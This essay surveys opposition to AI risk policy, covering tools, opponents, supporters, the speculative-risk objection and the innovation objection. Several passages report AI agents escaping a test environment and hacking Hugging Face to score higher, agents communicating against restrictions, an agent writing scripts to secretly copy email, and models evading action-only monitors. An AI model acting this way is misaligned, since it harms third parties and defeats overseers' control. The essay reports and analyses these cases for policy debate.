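# Opposition to AI risk policy: how it challenges the policy's legitimacy, and which replies work

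## What AI risk policy is and who opposes it

AI risk policy is the set of laws, standards and official bodies meant to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Governments began to build it in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe AI and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. It deals mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws usually define by the computing power or money used to develop them. Catastrophic risk means the chance of mass casualties, enormous damage or loss of human control over AI. Existential risk is the most extreme form, the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. AI risk policy is a small part of AI law. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, as McGuire notes in *The Coming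 AI Backlash*, including bills on unrelated matters such as where to build data centres.

Opposition came early and from more than one side. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces it to 2023, when warnings about extinction first reached a wide public. Technology enthusiasts answered that the danger was a fantasy, while researchers on bias and discrimination asked why a speculative problem was getting the attention that existing harms deserved. (Justen works for a journalism centre that takes money from a large funder of AI safety work.)

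### The tools

The most common tool of AI risk policy is the published safety plan. A developer writes down which severe harms its models might cause, how it checks for them and what it will do to prevent them, then publishes the document, often with commercial secrets redacted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington security policy think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes from the United States, Europe and industry, and found this duty in all of them. The comparison runs to June 2026.

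Requirements to report incidents are nearly as common. California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, normally gives a developer 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the authorities, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline.

There is much less agreement on testing, because the question is who should do it. Legislators in both New York and California included a requirement for outside evaluators, then removed it amid industry opposition. Illinois kept its requirement. At the federal level, five large developers have agreed to let a government centre for AI standards evaluate their models before release, but participation is voluntary.

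The stronger tools exist mostly as proposals. Licensing would require a company to get official permission for a powerful model, and OpenAI argued for it in 2023. Liability would make developers answer in court for the harm their models do. *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, in National Law Review, describes a draft bill in Congress that would let people sue when an AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it. Limits on development go furthest. Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (2025) covers an open letter of October 2025 that called for a ban on building "superintelligence", AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity, until the technology is reliably safe and controllable.

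The laws that American states have passed are modest compared with the proposals, and much public argument fails to distinguish between the two. S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by developers that took in at least $500 million the year before. They count harms as catastrophic from about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The European Union's AI Act sets its computing threshold ten times lower, and its code of practice adds large-scale manipulation and violations of basic rights to the list of risks. CSIS regards the most widely supported measures as the minimum that everyone involved could agree on. A strong objection to licensing may carry little weight against a requirement to publish a plan.

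### The case for acting

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence of harm comes in slowly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma", because governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Supporters of AI risk policy think waiting is the worse mistake, since a large enough catastrophe leaves no chance to correct it. They also doubt that companies can restrain themselves. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They argued that "intense competitive pressure" stops any one lab from slowing down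 alone. Supporters can also point to recent incidents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several, including OpenAI's disclosure that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) argues that OpenAI alone had chosen the model, the test and the safeguards to leave off, and that decisions this consequential need standards a government can enforce.

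### What opponents attack

Whether arguments like these persuade anyone depends partly on legitimacy, the belief among lawmakers and the public that a concern deserves official action and that the people raising it deserve a hearing. A concern can lack legitimacy even when the evidence for it is decent. A counter-movement is made up of organised groups that form to resist another movement's aims, and the term doesn't imply that either side is right. Both sides use frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that define the problem and so favour certain solutions. If people see a new model as a product, testing it before sale seems ordinary, but if they see it as a weapon in a race with China, delay seems reckless. Frames do not settle policy by themselves, though. Justen points out that nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China", and that people use the phrase to argue both for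 regulation at home, on the ground that it builds trust and speeds adoption, and for leaving companies alone.

An opponent of AI risk policy can attack the claim that the risk is real, the proposed remedy, or the people who raise the concern, and may make one of these attacks without the others. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, both called for "pacing" the development of the most capable models. David Sacks replied in a post that Townhall reproduced in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been President Trump's AI adviser until that March and then became co-chair of a White House technology council. Without disputing the danger, he wrote that he could not see what the two men saw in their labs, and that they should go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough.

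He did dispute the remedy. He objected to any suspension of antitrust law, which he said would let the companies form a cartel, and to a government approval process that would supersede product liability. He also told the people behind the campaign to stop pretending that their motive was "purely altruistic". If they would not slow down without new rules, he warned, the campaign would look like a bid for regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it covers instead of the public. In the same month, Trump disputed the risk itself. "The robots will not be taking over," he told the audience of a technology podcast, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*.

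A reply to one of these attacks does little against the others. The escape of OpenAI's agents is evidence about the risk, but it doesn't show whether a licence would have prevented the escape. Likewise, a rule that Anthropic profits from might still be a good one. Motive still matters, however, because outsiders seldom get to examine an unreleased model. Lawmakers have to take much of the evidence on the word of the companies that built it, so the value of that evidence depends partly on how far they trust those companies.

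### The opponents

Investors and companies that want light national rules have the most money. Their main vehicle is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its funders include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Some of this camp's ideas come from effective accelerationism, an online movement of late 2022 that treats faster technological progress as close to a moral duty. Its adherents fear that large firms will use safety talk to crush smaller ones, and that delay will mean losing cures and discoveries. The camp also has commercial motives. At investor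 events in San Francisco in October 2026, founders and funders welcomed the government's hands-off approach because they expected higher profits from AI-powered defence and security systems, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

A related group cares mostly about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter defending them. They argued largely on safety grounds that outsiders can inspect and repair open models, while relying on a handful of closed ones gives society a few single points of failure. OpenAI later signed the letter. According to Axios, it had also helped word *Pacing the Frontier*, and its president was funding Leading the Future, so a company's name is a poor guide to its people's views.

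Free-market think tanks object on principle to treating government as the default answer. A typical example, the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, argues that AI disinformation once again failed to disrupt an election, and that the market, civil society and users handle such problems better than an official arbiter of truth would. It also defends towns' right to refuse data centres but opposes a national ban.

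Sacks has been the leading voice among officials who allege regulatory capture. In an October 2025 post, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). But he has never spoken for the whole administration. According to the Hindustan Times, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, pressed for more scrutiny of AI companies after Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap an order that would have put models through an extended government review.

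Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton are the best-known scholars who doubt the forecasts. They hold that AI is transformative in the way that electricity or the internet was, and they reject both the utopian and the apocalyptic story. Justen observes that nobody lobbies or spends millions on behalf of this view. Despite their doubts, both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Kapoor as a member of the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

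Critics who put present harms first include Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI systems at Google until the company fired her in 2020, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The institute argues that worry about existential risk has often overshadowed the material harms of corporate control over AI and has drawn attention away from enforcing existing laws.

It makes little sense to treat these groups as a single opposition. AI Now and Leading the Future both object to talk of catastrophe, but they want nearly opposite things from government. AI Now criticizes Altman for telling Congress that regulation was "essential" and then, within fifteen months, lobbying against a minor safety provision. Even Sacks argued in his September post that product liability already disciplines the companies, which is far from asking for no law at all.

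### The supporters

The oldest group of supporters grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It began among philosophers at Oxford and first focused on the most effective ways to help people in extreme poverty. Some of its leading thinkers then came to give more moral weight to people not yet born. They reasoned that human extinction would also prevent every good life that might have followed, and by 2019 they ranked rogue AI as the most pressing extinction threat. The movement's main funder for work on AI risk is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes primarily from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Justen puts its spending on AI risk since 2016 at more than $530 million. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic, and critics can point to ties like this when they allege hidden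 interests.

The coalition has grown broader since it began. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, thought people who worry about AI were hard to dismiss as a fringe because they came from a mix of countries, professions and financial interests. Populists joined later. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has campaigned on the same side as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders against attempts to override state AI laws. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which one former Democratic and one former Republican congressman founded as a counterweight to Leading the Future. Both networks therefore have money from the AI industry, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* calls both "unabashed promoters of AI".

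Supporters of AI risk policy disagree among themselves at least as much as opponents do. Some regard Anthropic as the cautious company that can set a standard for the rest, and others as a hypocrite that builds what it warns against. They also differ over tactics. For years most advocates worked quietly inside labs, ministries and think tanks, while newer groups such as PauseAI prefer public protest. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes one side's worry that insiders end up lending safety credentials to companies that carry on regardless, and the other's that a mass movement would muddle the message or make it partisan. Supporters also disagree about what to concede in a deal. When a federal draft offered enforceable safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws on the same subject, known as preemption, prominent safety groups rejected it forcefully, although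 the policy writer Anton Leicht judged that the gains for safety "would unmistakably be real".

### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- 30 May 2023: Leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as the Center for AI Safety announces in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).
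- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes S.B. 1047, a California bill on frontier models much stricter than the later S.B. 53.
- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, a vote that Broadband Breakfast recalls in *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026).
- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, a week after Trump signs an order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).
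- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress in midterm elections on which the two rival AI networks spent more than $110 million.

The new Congress sits from January 2027. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trump keeps his veto, and most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate. In September 2026, he and the heads of technology companies signed a voluntary 308-word pact that calls for the leading labs to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor themselves. Federal preemption of state rules may be harder to settle than safety. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, told Broadband Breakfast before the vote that Democrats would refuse a bill that broadly overrides state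 rules, and that Trump was unlikely to sign one that leaves them in place.

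## The objection that the risks are too speculative

Many opponents of AI risk policy accept that AI already does harm but doubt that anyone knows enough about mass casualties or loss of control to write laws against them. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers also tend to dismiss existential risk as overblown and speculative, and they moved away from the subject at the 2025 Paris AI summit after two years of international meetings about safety.

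In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee lasting control over superintelligent AI, made an early attempt to sort the doubts about AI risk. He extended it with a co-author in 2023. The surveys help to separate doubts about timing and priorities from doubts about the technology. But the later one classifies sceptics by the kind of mistaken thinking he and his co-author see in them, so it assumes from the start that the sceptics are wrong.

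### What "safety" came to mean

A common complaint is that people have co-opted the term "AI safety" for speculative risks with "little basis in science", as Andrew Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), a letter welcoming Newsom's veto of S.B. 1047. Ng, who helped found Google's deep-learning team and runs a fund for AI start-ups, credited the point to Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute.

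The complaint has some force, because hardly anyone wants to vote against safety. If "safety" covers both a chatbot's bad medical advice and a machine that seizes power, a bill about machines seizing power can win support from people who want rules on medical advice. Ng expected the result to be "security theater" and lobbying that enriches a few people. He wanted legislators to regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology, and he approvingly quoted Newsom's reason for the veto, that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

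Safety engineers, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* explains, use "safety" to mean keeping risk within an acceptable threshold while a technology runs under its standard conditions. S.B. 1047, by contrast, dealt mainly with models that might cause mass casualties or huge financial losses. Catastrophes that have not happened cannot be counted as valve failures can, so critics demand that law follow measured harm. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who thought the bill close to science fiction and wanted a narrower one about specific near-term harms.

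It is fair to say that the word now covers more than it used to and that some advocates benefit from the broader meaning, but that isn't evidence of how large or small the newer risks are. Ng himself wanted more research into AI risks and more transparency about models.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton scholars Narayanan and Kapoor developed the sceptical case much further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI, however transformative, is a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

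Their argument starts with how quickly AI can spread. Researchers invent new AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations change how they work to use the products. Each step has its own speed limit. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

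Narayanan and Kapoor then apply this to misalignment, the catastrophic scenario that worries many supporters of AI risk policy, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. In a well-known example, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They answer that no organisation would give such a system so much power, because it would first have to do well at less important tasks. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would be taken out of use at once. A cleverer system might behave well until it had power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining the inside of the system and using other AI to detect it. They also point to society's ordinary defences, such as financial controls and secure infrastructure.

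Narayanan and Kapoor also define "speculative" more carefully than most people who use the word. They call a risk speculative when the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and more measurements settled whether it would. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance in the next decade isn't speculative in this sense, because no measurement today can show how the decade will go. Catastrophic misalignment is speculative by this definition, but that gives governments no reason to ignore it. Astronomers kept watching YR4, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal of policy.

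Their main disagreement with supporters of AI risk policy is therefore about remedies. They favour resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover, and oppose attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and that training is getting cheaper. Like open-weight companies, they also worry about single points of failure. In 2026 they argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They cite a 1995 Senate bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online, and the government's attempts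 to restrict encryption, which online banking now depends on.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the same essay that the argument from slow adoption does not cover misuse, because attackers can use AI without waiting for slow organisational change. People who cite the essay tend to leave this out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, but they think that spending money on defending them would do more good than restricting models.

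By November 2026 the position had moved some way from ordinary scepticism. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. The limit, in their view, is how fast people and institutions can change. They take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents had produced. Narayanan had already written, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement.

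Other sceptics have found support in companies' own figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compares influential forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The forecasts extrapolate from a chart by the evaluation group METR, which measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Naam found that from June to October, the length of the real work tasks that OpenAI's systems completed at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. This is good evidence about the timing of AI progress but weaker evidence about its danger, because systems that improve more slowly than forecast can still become dangerous.

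Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay on AI as normal technology describes what they regard as the median outcome, and they decline to put probabilities on the others. But people who write laws against catastrophe are worried about an unlikely outcome far from the median, so a reader could accept the whole forecast and still want precautions. Some replies miss this and focus on readers' psychology instead. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

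### Why waiting for evidence can fail

The best reply to the demand for measured harm is the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is that rules made early may be bad but waiting may make them useless. The dilemma is worse for AI than for most products. Cars crash one at a time, so a government can work out a crash rate and tighten the rules long before anything happens that a country couldn't recover from. With a new and dangerous AI capability, the first clear evidence might be a disaster of that scale. Models also change within months, so a careful study may describe a system that its developer has already replaced.

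In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They add that industries have previously used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They don't dispute the value of evidence, and conclude that lawmakers who want evidence-based policy should start with rules that produce evidence.

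The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew an analogy with nuclear energy in the comments under his blog post *Sad times for AI safety*. If someone assessing its dangers in 1939 had been allowed to consider only harms already observed, they would have had only a few cases of radiation poisoning to go on. The analogy works well against the claim that only past harm can count. It works less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, because physicists in 1939 had a theory of fission and had measured the energy it released, while nobody has an equivalent theory that predicts when an AI system will escape control.

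Supporters differ on how to act under the dilemma. Amodei wants to start with transparency laws such as S.B. 53, so that the evidence they produce can justify binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that he also thinks powerful AI may be only a year or two away, and governments rarely pass two rounds of legislation that fast. LawAI, a legal research group, argues for "optionality", meaning that governments should build the capacity to respond to a broad range of futures without betting on one. Its argument assumes a real possibility, within ten years, of AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change on that scale to take decades, but much of what they recommend for resilience would give governments the same capacity.

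### A worked example, and the sceptic's answer

Simple arithmetic makes it easier to see what each side has to assume. All the numbers here are illustrative and describe no actual rule. Let p be the chance each year of a catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the danger that a rule removes and C what the rule costs each year. On average the rule saves p × r × L a year, so it pays for itself when

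p × r × L > C

Suppose the rule costs $1 billion a year, removes a tenth of the danger (r = 0.1), and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Then r × L is $100 billion, and p has to exceed 1% a year. That is a fairly alarming belief, since it adds up to nearly a 10% chance over a decade. The yearly chance needed to justify the same $1 billion changes a lot with the other assumptions:

| Share of danger removed (r) | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion |
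|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

The cost of the rule matters just as much. If it costs $10 million a year, as a duty to publish a safety plan might, the threshold in the central case drops from 1% to 0.01%. S.B. 53 counts a harm as catastrophic starting at $1 billion in damage, but a rule costing $1 billion a year could not pay for itself by preventing a loss that small. The economic case for expensive rules therefore rests almost entirely on much larger disasters, for which there is the least evidence.

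A sceptic will answer that p and r are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why this is worse than ordinary uncertainty. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. For an AI catastrophe, we have no record of similar events and no precise model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If one forecaster says 10% a year and another says 0.01%, the rule in the example is worth $10 billion a year by the first estimate and $10 million a year by the second, so the formula's result depends on what its user already believed.

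The guess about r may be even less reliable, because nobody has measured how much danger a licence removes. The true value could be negative if licensing left the market to a few companies, because a flaw in one model would then expose everyone who relied on it. In that case, no value of p would justify the rule. Treating human extinction as infinitely bad doesn't help either, because that would justify any rule with the slightest chance of preventing it, however much harm the rule did.

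This is a strong objection to presenting such a calculation as proof, but it also applies to the other side. Someone who confidently calls the rule in the example a waste of money has assumed, with no better grounds, that p is below 1% or that r is very small. The formula also leaves out the value of learning. A duty to report incidents may remove little danger directly, but it narrows the range of plausible values for p, which helps with every later decision.

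### What 2026 added

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment while the company was measuring the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, with some safeguards lowered for the test. According to Metz, in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, to find information that would help them pass. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. In August, OpenAI admitted that it had seen models escaping the test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

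Officials at first expressed concern but did little else. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported two days after OpenAI's statement that the White House was monitoring the incident. The FBI declined to comment, while others asked OpenAI for more transparency (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). The breach also prompted new calls for regulation and for different ways of testing frontier models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*). European rules may not have covered the model that OpenAI blamed. In September, a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control in practical terms, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system (Hindustan Times, *'Significant loss of control'*).

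*OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack reached four accounts, and that some researchers thought people were making too much of it, describing it as noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called it "primarily a public-relations story" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. He thinks OpenAI talks up the danger of its products because danger implies power, which attracts investment and favourable treatment from regulators. That suspicion is reasonable for the July statement, which advertised "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It explains the August report less well, since few companies would advertise that they had ignored a warning for weeks. Hugging Face had also detected and reported the break-in before OpenAI said anything in public.

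The Hugging Face breach is direct evidence against one part of the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and that organisations grant a system access to important things only after it has proved reliable. These models were still in testing, and nobody had granted them access to Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had told them to attack and had lowered their safeguards, the damage was limited, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI. The breach shows that an AI system can act outside its operators' control and harm a third party, but it is much weaker evidence about the chance of a trillion-dollar loss.

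The record of similar cases that sceptics said was missing has begun to form, at least for small losses of control. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mentioned OpenAI agents that had used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and others that had attacked a software repository. They placed their own view between those of the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

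The right remedy is still unsettled. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded that safety "will be solved in the open", with broad access to AI for every defender (Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026)). A supporter of licensing could use the same facts to argue that no company should run such a test without permission.

In December the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which is one of the main things overseers check. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones had. The researchers had ordered the escapes, so the result measures the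 models' ability, not their inclination. Even so, it weakens the assurance that developers will catch deception during testing, and it means some of the evidence sceptics ask for may become harder to collect.

### What divides believers from doubters

If the dispute were about facts, incidents like these would gradually settle it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tests whether it is about facts, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Many AI researchers and executives have given long interviews on the programme. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. The study then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different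 speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs, and looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a difference that does not depend on any other.

Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the roots, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and values 11%. Current facts were more common among the premises, at 39%. The pairing of Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the danger is overstated, is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether a serious failure would be recoverable. Across the whole set, pessimists most often described a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for people. Optimists most often replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that a designed machine would lack the drives that evolution gave animals.

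The study is limited because its speakers were guests on one podcast, not legislators, and most of them never debated each other. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196, but this tested only the extraction, not the comparison between speakers. Koçak and colleagues do point to an earlier project that had opposing experts talk for months and also traced the disagreement to forecasts and causal models.

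The result helps explain why the Hugging Face breach settled so little. Thickstun and Russell mostly agree on what happened, but they interpret it differently. Thickstun sees a case of software finding security holes, which defenders can use too. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned for years about losing control of AI, sees part of a trend toward systems more powerful than the people running them. Another incident of the same size would probably fit both interpretations.

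### How much proof a preventive law needs

The podcast study was about people's beliefs about the danger, so its finding that values matter little may not apply to what the law should do. Narayanan and Kapoor object to licences partly because of a value, that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Supporters of AI risk policy start from a different value, that nobody should impose a risk of irreversible disaster on everyone else without showing that it is small. Each side therefore puts the burden of proof on the other, and when the evidence is thin, the side with that burden loses the argument.

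This objection hardly matters for some policies. Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, listed measures that both they and the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress towards superintelligence, could support. These included transparency from developers, independent audits, keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. The last is a precaution against something that has not happened, and the best-known sceptics accept it. Disclosure laws like S.B. 53 need little proof of the risks.

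The dispute is sharpest over licences, approval before release and limits on development. Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly argue that the bar for justifying a restriction should rise with its severity, but the bar should also fall as the possible loss gets larger and harder to reverse. Licensing is a severe restriction aimed at losses that could be large and hard to reverse, so both rules apply. Reasonable people will weigh them differently, and no experiment can settle which weighting is right.

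Evidence could still narrow the disagreement a good deal. Regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research would help test the forecasts, and Narayanan has already said that recursive self-improvement could overturn his view. Records of incidents outside test environments, involving systems that nobody had told to attack anything, would help show whether misalignment is a real danger at scale. Comparing incident rates before and after companies adopt a safeguard would provide a measured value for r. It would also help if each side committed itself in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, and supporters could ask them which observation would justify requiring a licence.

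The companies hold much of this evidence, and the New York and California laws do not include the outside evaluators who could have collected some of it.

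## The objection that rules slow innovation and help China

Someone can take the dangers of AI seriously and still oppose rules against them on the grounds that they delay products, drive start-ups to give up and shrink the US lead over China. The fullest statements of this case come from the White House, the Cato Institute and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who also help to fund Leading the Future. They argue that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave the building of models alone, because rules on models burden small firms most. They add that the burden becomes unworkable when fifty states write their own rules, and that a country that slows itself down this way will lose to China.

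### Uses and models

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues a16z's case from the history of technology. Congress never regulated the protocols underneath the web and email, but website operators who broke the law were still liable. Similarly, courts punish people who attack others with hammers, without anyone writing a code for hammer makers. Fraud and civil rights violations are illegal whether or not the offender uses AI, so Perault would rather train prosecutors than regulate models. In a16z's podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, he and two colleagues add that rules on development are hard to define and will soon be outdated because the definition of AI keeps changing. They would wait until researchers better understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people could already do.

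This works for most harms, such as fraud, where there is an offender and a victim and a court can act afterwards. It works less well when the harm comes before anyone has used the product. The Hugging Face breach began inside a company's own test, with a model that had no customers. Existing law did reach OpenAI, which is a point in Perault's favour. Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stronger rules, reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California's attorney general is suing the company over the attacks. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, which is acceptable for a break-in that reached four accounts and useless for a catastrophe that no company could pay for. McGuire compares frontier models with medicines, which the government tests before anyone may sell them, even though poisoning people is already a crime.

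The line between use and development is hard to draw even for legislators who want new powers. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The bill therefore might not have covered the breach that prompted it.

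The firm also accepts some rules on models, so its position is less absolute than the slogan. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human control, and accepts a national transparency standard for the more powerful models. Developers would disclose who built a model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, what it is for, which languages it supports and on what terms people may use it. S.B. 53 requires a developer to explain how it checks for and prevents severe harm, which nothing on a16z's list covers. The firm disagrees with supporters of AI risk policy about which facts a government may demand and whether officials should be able to stop a release.

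### Small firms and open models

Compliance is largely a fixed cost, so it burdens small companies more than large ones. Perault's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025) contrasts platforms that have hundreds or even thousands of lawyers with start-ups that have no full-time lawyer and would have to pull engineers off the product to deal with a new law. If a safety plan and incident reports cost every company $1 million a year, a start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on them, while a company with $500 million would spend 0.2%. Applying such a rule to every company would protect the largest ones from competition.

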